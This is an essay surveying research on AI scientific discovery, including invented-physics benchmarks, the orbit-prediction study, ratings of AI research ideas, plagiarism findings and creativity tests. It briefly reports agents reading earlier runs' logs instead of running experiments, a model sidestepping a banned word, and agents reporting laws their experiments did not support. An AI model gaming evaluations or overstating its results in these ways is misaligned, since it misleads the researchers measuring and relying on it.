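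Some problems are also poorly disguised. One asked for an associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from part of it, for data arranged in a hierarchy. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B independently proposed building the memory in hyperbolic space, as the published paper had. Machine learning researchers have used hyperbolic space for hierarchies for years, because the available room in it grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. The word "hierarchical" therefore gives anyone who knows the field most of the answer.

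The models did worse when the answer lay in another field. One paper speeds up AI agents with a technique from processor design called speculative execution, in which a chip guesses its next instructions, starts on them and discards the work if the guess was wrong. Both models instead suggested storing earlier results and running faster code. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models know many methods and where people usually apply them, but not the connections between fields. They give only a few examples, and the OpenAI model that later applied algebraic number theory to Erdős's geometry problem shows that a newer system can make such a connection. The test problems also belong to what Kuhn called normal science, because solving them doesn't require giving up a basic concept.

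### Five episodes with the names removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment on real changes of theory. The researchers gave an open model from OpenAI, with 20 billion weights, two rival accounts of the same facts and asked which was the reinterpretation. Three of the five pairs came from history:

- special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory;
- dark energy, which would explain why distant exploding stars look fainter than expected by making the universe expand ever faster, and grey dust, which would simply dim them;
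- quasicrystals, solids whose atoms are ordered but never repeat, and Linus Pauling's view that these were ordinary crystals grown together at angles.

The researchers made up the other two pairs. The model saw each question in three versions, one with the real names, one with meaningless substitutes for every name and symbol, and one with the substitutes but without the figures showing how well each account fitted the data. It answered each version 12 times, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

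| Episode | Named | Renamed | Renamed, without fit figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it was recalling the answer and not judging the theories.

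Relativity stayed at 100% because renaming changes the letters in an equation but not its shape. If we measure speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the factor γ in the Lorentz transformation becomes

$$(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$$

Replacing *v* with a meaningless letter such as *q* gives $(1-q^2)^{-1/2}$, which anyone who has studied relativity will recognise. The researchers could disguise it further by changing variables, but setting $v = \tanh\varphi$, for example, turns the factor into $\cosh\varphi$, a form that relativity textbooks also use.

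Relativity raises the averages because the model gave 12 correct answers on it in every condition. On the other four episodes, the model got only 17 of 48 answers (35%) right in the renamed condition. On the made-up pairs, it picked the wrong account three times out of four, which looks more like a consistent preference than guessing.

The made-up pairs also suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. No model can remember an episode that the researchers had just written, yet meaningful names raised the score on those pairs from 25% to 83%. Names identify the quantities, and a physicist without them would probably do worse too. Renaming therefore hinders understanding as well as recall. The test also used only five questions, each asked 12 times, so the difference between conditions could change considerably with another five.

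### A world where force sets speed

An invented world avoids the problem of recognition more completely, since no history book describes its laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* contains a simple example. In our world, a steady force makes a body speed up, according to $F = ma$. In the invented world

$$F = mv$$

so the force determines the speed directly. A push of 6 units on a body of mass 2 gives it a speed of 3 at once, and it stops the moment the push ends. In our world, the same push would give the body an acceleration of 3, so that after 4 seconds it would have a speed of 12 and would coast on by itself. Since weight is proportional to mass, everything in the invented world falls at the same constant speed.

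The models received 12 plain descriptions, but not the equation. One described a block that moves at full speed the instant someone starts pulling it. The models had to state rules that explained all 12 descriptions without using words such as "acceleration" or "momentum". In fresh sessions, they rewrote their rules more precisely, predicted what would happen in new situations and checked their own work for errors.

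Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts. Six of the 15 passed, and nine passed on content alone. Gemini reverted to $F = ma$ in four of its attempts. GPT-5.5 got the content right every time but failed three attempts because its lists of rules were repetitive or poorly organised.

A second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which a cart stops once nobody pushes it and heavy things fall faster than light ones. Again, 6 of 15 attempts passed, and models often slipped back into modern ideas. In one answer, Claude got around a ban on the word "density" by describing bodies as "denser".

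In the hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, whether it is the swing of a spring, the warmth of a sealed cup, the spin of a top or the size of an orbit. A swing of 10 centimetres shrinks to

$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$$

centimetres in 100 seconds. All 15 attempts failed. The models made 60 numerical predictions and got the direction of change right in every one, but the amount was wrong in 23. Most often they assumed that energy was the thing that shrank. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about half a per cent and would still measure 6 centimetres after 100 seconds.

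The score of zero makes the models look worse than they were, because an attempt passed only if all four of its numerical predictions were right. The models got 62% of predictions right, so if the errors were independent, only about one attempt in seven would pass. The self-checks are more worrying, because when an attempt contained an error, the model's own review found none in at least two thirds of cases in each of the three worlds.

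### Agents that run their own experiments

In Albert, a benchmark from the British research funding agency ARIA, the models have to gather the observations themselves. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. Several copies of a language model divide the work. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one decides which to test, and one runs the experiment with the world's three to six instruments. Another condenses the notes when they grow too long. A run ends when the system submits a theory or after 24 hours.

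GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five. The scoring is generous, because Rowstron and Chadha report the best of three runs and don't deduct points for rules that the model made up. A model that finds every rule in one run out of three, on average, would get full marks with probability

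$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

In early runs, agents could see folders containing the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read these instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this dishonest, because old results are relevant evidence and the instructions hadn't ruled out using them. But a run that uses old results no longer measures discovery, so the researchers now isolate each run. An Einstein test needs the same isolation as well as clean training text, because a capable agent with access to files or the web may look for the answer.

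ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules that the models missed required a new idea or just more experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) raises another concern, that language models may have an unfair advantage in worlds that language models helped to design.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds, half of them published, in which particles move under unfamiliar forces. The agent chooses each test particle's starting position, speed and charge, and when to measure it. The simulator returns slightly noisy positions and speeds. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which reuses three of the worlds, reports a limit of 16 rounds of experiments. The agent then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words.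 It passes if the squared error of its predictions is below a tenth of the natural variation and a model acting as judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

Whether an agent finds the right law depends heavily on which experiments it chooses. Suppose the force in an invented world is ordinary gravity multiplied by $e^{-r/L}$, where *r* is the distance and *L* is a fixed length. At a distance of 0.1*L*, the force is still 90% as strong as ordinary gravity, but at 3*L* it is only 5% as strong. An agent that keeps its test particles close together will probably conclude it has found Newton's law.

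The best of the eleven models tested passed the tests in about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Inferring Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus was a similar task. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations. Wiemann and colleagues also cite a study of AI agents in eight fields of science, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

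NewtonBench leaves the model less to discover. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes it as having 27 tasks in each of 12 areas of physics, all based on altered versions of known laws. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and that a little noise in the measurements halved their performance.

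*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares real data with data from invented equations. Memory helped the models recover published laws. The agents often tried a better law than the one they submitted. Asking them to choose among their own candidates made up little of the difference.

### Noticing that something is odd

In all these benchmarks, the model knows there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their benchmark, LongChang, places an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes. The agent can push, throw, carry and release objects, wait, and build instruments such as a pendulum. The instructions ask it only to explore freely, for up to 100 turns. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics is different, and the other scene is normal.

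In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any movable object switches the force off for ten units of time. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay before the red ball restarted, checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

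An agent got credit for a discovery only if its law was right and its recorded experiments supported everything it reported. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but its experiments never fully supported its reports. GPT-6-Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when it was told that laws might be different and given a clue about the scene. Raising its limit from 100 turns to 500 made no real difference, because it usually stopped after about 40. When it could not build instruments, its rate fell to 4.8%.

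Looking harder for anomalies can also lead agents to false discoveries. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36% of reports on the normal scene for announcing a false law or making claims the experiments didn't support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it, though the ball had already been moving when the agent pushed it. Whether an agent is good at noticing anomalies therefore depends on both how often it investigates real ones and how often its reports on the normal scene are rejected. An agent that found everything suspicious would do well on the first measure alone.

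LongChang comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing for the kind of unusual question Einstein asked about the magnet and the coil. The resemblance is limited because LongChang's altered scenes contain behaviour that contradicts ordinary physics, whereas the magnet and the coil behaved as the accepted theory predicted.

### Kepler, Newton and a model trained on orbits

People have long predicted the motions of the planets without knowing the law behind them. In the early seventeenth century, the German astronomer Johannes Kepler found three regularities in the observations of his former employer, Tycho Brahe:

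1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two focal points.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.
3. The square of a planet's period *T* is proportional to the cube of *a*, half the long axis of its ellipse.

If we measure *T* in years and *a* in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the third law is $T^2 = a^3$. For Mars, *a* is 1.524, so *T* is the square root of 3.54, or 1.88 years.

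Kepler's laws contain neither mass nor force. In 1687, Newton derived them from a law of gravitation and his laws of motion. Any two bodies, with masses *M* and *m* at a distance *r*, attract each other with the force

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

A planet in a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. Setting the force equal to mass times acceleration gives

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

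which is Kepler's third law for a circle, except that the constant now contains the mass of the Sun. The same formula works for Jupiter's moons, with Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's. Newton's law also connects orbits to falling objects. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so its acceleration should be 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second squared, and its orbit shows that it is.

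In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions for solar systems outside the training data.

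They then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to give the force on each planet. If its internal picture of an orbit used Newton's quantities, this should have been easy to learn from a few examples, because the force is a simple function of them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit given numbers, to find out what law the predicted forces followed. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was

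$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

They explain the result by the training, since a network that predicts the next token only has to track whatever affects that token. They found something similar in a network trained on the board game Othello. When they asked it to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced still implied the right set of legal moves.

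Part of the orbit result follows from the experimental design, though. A planet's mass cancels when one calculates its path around the Sun, for the same reason that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so the positions that the network received revealed almost nothing about a planet's mass. Because the force is proportional to that mass, even Newton couldn't have calculated these forces from the orbits alone. The comparison model received the masses directly. The design doesn't explain the whole failure, because someone who knew Newton's law and guessed an average mass for every planet would still predict a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form.

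Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including noise, so despite the five formulas, the network may have had no law of gravity at all.

The training data also did little to favor Newton's theory over Kepler's laws. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's laws describe every orbit almost perfectly, and the data contained no tides, falling stones or moons that would have required anything more. The researchers also rounded each coordinate to coarse steps of about a seventieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. At the distance of Mars, one step covers about half a degree as seen from the Sun. Kepler had abandoned a circular orbit for Mars over a mismatch of 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of that.

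Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers built his laws of motion into it. Finding the formula that connects force and mass seems much easier once a network has those concepts.

张 reported in September 2026 that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the paper, thinks AI cannot yet infer a general model of the world from sparse data. The orbit experiment supports this for a fairly small network that passively learned to predict positions. It is weaker evidence about agents that can write down hypotheses and choose their own experiments. Such agents found the laws of about half the worlds in DiscoverPhysics.

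### Finding a law without changing a concept

The tests differ in how much of the discovery their designers have already made for the model.

| Test | Quantities the model receives | Does it know there is a law to find? | Existing knowledge that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | All the relevant ones | Yes | The original law |
| The $F = mv$ world | Everyday descriptions of pushes, pace and heaviness | Yes | Motion in thick syrup, where speed is roughly proportional to force |
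| DiscoverPhysics | Positions, speeds and charges, but not hidden particles | Yes | Theories of dark matter and extra dimensions |
| LongChang | Positions, motion and instrument readings | No | Ordinary physics, as a contrast |
| Orbit experiment | Positions only | No | None, since it trained only on orbits |

All five tests make it hard to recite a finished answer, but most also set the concepts in advance. A model that finds $F = mv$ is relating pushes, pace and heaviness, which the descriptions already mention. This is much like Kepler's discovery of the relation between a planet's period and its distance, a real achievement that Boden would probably call exploratory. Einstein's step beyond Lorentz was different because he kept the equations but changed the meaning of "time".

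The worlds with hidden particles require more, because the agent has to propose something that its measurements don't directly show. But invisible matter and extra dimensions are familiar ideas in physics, so a model can choose one from what it has read. Similarly, a simulated universe with a low speed limit would force a physicist of 1890 to rethink time, but a current model already knows relativity. To test whether a model can form an unfamiliar concept, the designers would have to think of one themselves and build a world around it.

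A benchmark that scored only predictions would rate Lorentz's theory and Einstein's equally, because the two make the same predictions. Wiemann and colleagues cite this case as a reason to score explanations too. But their judge compares each explanation with one that people wrote in advance, so an agent might lose points for finding a deeper explanation than the designers did.

Even an empty theory can do well on tests of prediction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested a description that replaces every state of a system with zero. Since zero always stays zero, the description predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed a common test for simplified models on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The researchers could reject it only by also requiring that a description preserve quantities they had chosen in advance. In a scientific revolution, scientists argue partly about which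 quantities a theory has to explain.

Some concepts didn't come from fitting data. The same paper examines eight new concepts in the standard theory of particle physics and finds that its method, which introduces a concept only when measurements require it, accounts for two. One of these is the neutrino, which physicists proposed because energy seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Four of the others were introduced without such a measurement. Physicists proposed the property of quarks called colour, for example, because one known particle seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. If the three differ in colour, they are no longer identical. Similarly, without the Higgs particle or something like it, the theory gives probabilities above 100% for some collisions at high energy. General relativity also began with a conflict between accepted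 theories, but the invented worlds described here give a model observations to explain and no inconsistent theory to repair.

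## Studies that rate or predict research ideas

The designers of an invented world know which law a model should find, but there is no known correct answer against which to check a new research idea. Researchers have therefore asked experts to rate ideas that nobody has tried yet, or tested whether models can predict ideas that people later published.

### The blind comparison of 2024

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from people and from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, and gave each ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models. The competing proposals came from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, such as mathematics or factual accuracy, the system retrieved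 up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then ran a five-round tournament in which Claude chose the better of two proposals. Given pairs of past conference submissions, Claude had picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

A language model rewrote the researchers' and the system's proposals in the same style, and experts in a small trial could then tell them apart only half the time, no better than guessing. A panel of 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of each proposal. On a scale from 1 to 10 for novelty, the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84, the ideas the system picked from its own output averaged 5.64, and the ideas an experimenter picked by hand from that output averaged 5.81. The system's picks scored slightly lower than the researchers' ideas on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall, but both differences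 could easily be due to chance.

The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The system submitted the ideas it ranked highest from about 200 distinct ideas on each topic. Being able to choose from so many ideas is an advantage of a machine, but the study therefore compared selected ideas from the system with fairly typical ideas from people.

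The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea in half and used one half's scores to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gave 71.9% for submissions to the ICLR conference, where reviewers read finished papers. When individual ratings are this noisy, an average over 49 ideas can still be informative, but a high score for one idea means little.

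### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A good rating doesn't guarantee that an idea works, so *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the system and 19 from people. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

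| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but differences of that size could be due to chance if each idea is counted once. It is safer to conclude that the system's lead disappeared.

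Reviewers of a proposal had often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons and high costs. Six of the AI proposals had also called for human evaluation of the output, which was too expensive, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving those six out did not change the result. The tournament is another likely reason, because Claude chose proposals by how they read, which favours persuasive writing as well as good ideas. The human proposals had not gone through such a filter.

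Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers as proposals tended to excite them less as finished work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can propose now. The warning about relying on ratings is less dated because it concerns the human reviewers. Some more recent AI hypotheses have held up in laboratory tests, which is much stronger evidence than a rating.

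### Ideas that experts traced to earlier papers

Reviewers can also call an idea novel because they don't know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from a cheaper run of the 2024 system, four proposals that its developers had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a program that writes whole research papers.

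The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check.

The researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), seven of which were direct copies. Six more cases, whose source authors they could not reach, would raise the share to 36%. The experts judged only two of the documents completely original. The confirmed cases included five of the 14 documents that developers had presented as examples. The system's plagiarism check, in which Claude compared each proposal with papers from a search engine, had removed only about 1% of proposals.

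With 50 documents, a result of 24% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, and experts told to look for overlap will find some in people's work too. The score of 4 is especially hard to interpret because much good research mixes two or three earlier methods, which Boden would call combinational creativity. Such mixing is plagiarism only when the earlier work isn't credited. The seven direct copies are better evidence about originality, since a step-by-step match adds nothing new.

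This is compatible with the finding that experts rated the same system's ideas as more novel than people's. The 2024 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and cited existing papers as a reason to doubt an idea's novelty in 80 of the 298 reviews. But nobody remembers every paper in a fast-growing field, and a model may have been trained on nearly all of them. Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to a person and ideas that are new in history therefore applies to judges as well, because a novelty rating mostly measures whether an idea is new to the reviewer.

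### Predicting the next paper from its sources

Another way to judge an idea is to compare it with one that people have had. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task called insight anticipation, in which a model receives summaries of two earlier papers and has to state the idea of a later paper that built on both. In the AlphaGo example, one earlier paper describes neural networks that predict promising actions, the other describes programs that improve by playing against themselves, and the later paper's idea is to combine the two to play Go.

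He-Yueya and colleagues built the test from 17,839 papers, each with at least two citations. For each paper, a language model read the full text, identified two cited papers whose ideas the paper combined, and explained the combination. Another model rewrote the explanation as a statement that did not mention the paper that combined them. If two papers combined the same pair of sources, the researchers kept only the more cited one.

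A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the published idea. A score of 5 or 6 means a partial overlap that misses at least one central mechanism. On 60 answers, the judge's scores correlated fairly well (0.76) with those of two doctoral students. On 7,504 test papers, Gemini 3 Pro itself averaged 4.43 and Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion weights, averaged 4.75, so greater size alone evidently didn't help.

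The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, using a separate judge's similarity scores as the reward. The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, averaged 5.97. Although it had trained only on papers about language, it also improved on physics, biology and economics. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the published ideas raised its score only to 5.01, so GIANTS-4B had probably learned more than the style of the answers.

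The biggest doubt is whether the models had already seen the answers. He-Yueya and colleagues tested on papers from after 1 July 2023 and used earlier ones for the extra training. This keeps the test papers out of the extra training, but not out of the pre-training of Qwen3 or Gemini, which are newer than many of those papers. The low scores suggest that the models weren't simply reproducing papers from memory. But reinforcement learning that rewards a match with a published paper also rewards remembering the paper, so some of the improvement could be better recall. Testing only on papers published after each model's knowledge cutoff would help settle this.

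The test also makes the task easier by giving the model the right pair of papers to combine. Someone who has read 1,000 relevant papers would have 499,500 pairs to choose from. The instructions for building the dataset allow the "insight" to be a minor design choice in the later paper. Because the answer always combines two earlier ideas, the test measures recombination. It could not include Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, which has no reference list. The judge has instructions to mark down answers that propose a new framework or direction, so a model would lose points even if its idea were better than the published one.

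### Creativity tests and the top tenth of people

Psychologists often measure creative potential with short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. An embedding model gives the similarity *s* of every pair, which is close to 1 for closely related words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ten words make 45 pairs, and the score is

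$$100\left(1 - \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\right)$$

An average similarity of 0.19 gives a score of 81. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly that average for 26,585 people.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with models, used 100,000 people. It found that several models released up to June 2025 beat the average person on the word test, but none reached the average of the top half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is higher than about 79% of people's scores, and the average of the top tenth is higher than about 96%. When the researchers raised the setting that makes GPT-4 choose less likely words, its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

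This comparison favours the people, however. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues selected the top tenth of people by their scores on this same test, but averaged all of a model's responses. The best 50 of a model's 500 responses would also score higher than the full set.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, avoid this problem by counting the individual model responses that are as good as those of the top tenth of people. All 14 models they tested beat the average person on the uses task, but only 0.28% of the models' responses matched the top tenth. The share would be 10% if models' responses were distributed like people's. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found that models had no advantage on average and that people had an advantage among the highest scores.

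The results also depend on how hard people try. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* replicated an earlier study but gave participants more time and better instructions for the uses task. The models still scored higher on average, but their lead on each participant's best answer disappeared. A September 2026 review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, notes that the models' training text may include the questions and good answers from the classic tests, which are older than the models. It recommends treating the models' scores as upper limits.

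Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models of up to 2.4 trillion weights, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models did better on the word test, but the gains shrank with size. The curve they fitted peaks at about 100 billion weights and then falls. The fall is weak evidence that the largest models do worse, because a curve of that type has to turn somewhere and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap at the top may have narrowed.

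### Answers that resemble one another

A developer can run a model thousands of times and keep the best result, but this helps only if the answers differ. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, and later batches contained fewer and fewer new ones. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found similar repetition in word lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

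Switching to another model doesn't seem to add much variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found less variety in AI's ideas than in people's in all five datasets it compared, though the AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Using AI may also make people's ideas more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six measurements and found that people produced noticeably less varied ideas with AI help than without it.

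Jiang and colleagues (2025) overstated their well-known claim of an "Artificial Hivemind", in which models from many companies give nearly the same answers to open questions. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor and the pickpocket.

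Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that Jiang and colleagues had judged the similarity of answers to the same question against that of answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. They instead looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the similarity threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Neither team collected answers from people, many of whom might also compare time to a river.

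Even so, an answer that turns up four times in five shows how strongly models favour familiar ideas. Repeated attempts are a poor way to find a rare, disruptive insight when most of them give the same answer. The rare metaphors did appear, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Repeating one prompt may therefore underestimate what a model can produce.

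### Why ratings are a poor guide to disruptive ideas

Experts often misjudge an idea that breaks with what they know, as Planck and his colleagues did with Einstein's light quanta in 1913. A panel of physicists that year would probably have rated the idea high on novelty and low on everything else.

Averaging reviewers' scores makes this worse. An idea that gets 10 from one reviewer and 2 from three others averages 4, so it loses to a safe idea that all four give 5. Automatic judges can have the same bias, because developers often calibrate them on past human decisions. Si and colleagues chose Claude for the tournament because it could predict which papers a conference had accepted. He-Yueya and colleagues also checked GIANTS-4B with a judge that another team had trained to predict which papers attract more citations.

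The rating studies don't show that experts penalize novelty. In the 2024 study, a proposal's overall score rose with its novelty score (a correlation of 0.73) and was almost unrelated to its feasibility score (0.10). But every proposal was a new prompting technique, so reviewers didn't have to give up anything they believed to rate one highly. The argument that raters reject disruptive ideas relies on historical cases, which are biased towards resisted ideas that turned out to be right.

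Creativity tests are an even more indirect measure of disruptive insight than research ratings are. Haase and colleagues cite an analysis that compared how strongly individual traits correlate with other signs of creativity. Divergent thinking had the strongest correlation, at 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in those signs between people. Nobody has shown that this weak link holds for language models.

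The word test also rewards distance between words, not connections between them. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the test mainly captures novelty, and compares models with a program that picks words at random, which might score well without producing any idea. Einstein's definition of simultaneity would score low, because clocks, light and time are closely related words. This fits the finding that papers with unusual combinations of sources tend to be less disruptive.

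All these tests also give the model the question, and finding the question was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Listing a hundred good uses for a brick shows only fluency within the rules of the task.

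## What AI has found in mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so evaluating results in mathematics depends much less on raters than evaluating research ideas does. In 2026 language models answered several of the most famous questions in mathematics. Many of the answers came with code in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. These results are almost certainly true, but a proof checker cannot measure how original they are.

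Some mathematical results prove a statement that people already believed. Others construct an object that people thought impossible, or contain a method that works on further problems. A few introduce a concept. In the 1840s the German mathematician Ernst Kummer, working on questions about whole numbers that others had posed, found that unique factorisation into primes fails in some larger number systems. He restored it with "ideal numbers", which led to the modern notion of an ideal, and whole areas of algebra now depend on that notion. A language model that produced something comparable would have a much stronger claim to a CDI than one that produced only a correct answer.

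### Erdős's question about unit distances

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side.

For large *n*, Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The point with coordinates *a* and *b* can be written as the number $a+bi$, where *i* is the square root of −1. Two points whose difference is $a+bi$ are $\sqrt{m}$ apart if $a^2+b^2=m$. Since $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, and the signs and the order can vary, every point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns all these distances into unit distances.

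The number 65 works well because both of its prime factors break up further in this number system:

$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

A step of length $\sqrt{65}$ takes one factor from each pair, which gives four choices, and each can point in four directions at right angles, for a total of 16 steps. Including the prime 17 doubles the number of neighbours to 32 but requires a grid about 17 times as large. With the six primes 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and 41, each point has 256 neighbours, but the grid needs nearly 50 million points. If the number of neighbours is written as a power of *m*, the exponent falls from 0.66 to 0.49 and then 0.31. It keeps falling towards 0 because each new prime only doubles the number of neighbours but enlarges the grid by a greater factor than the last.

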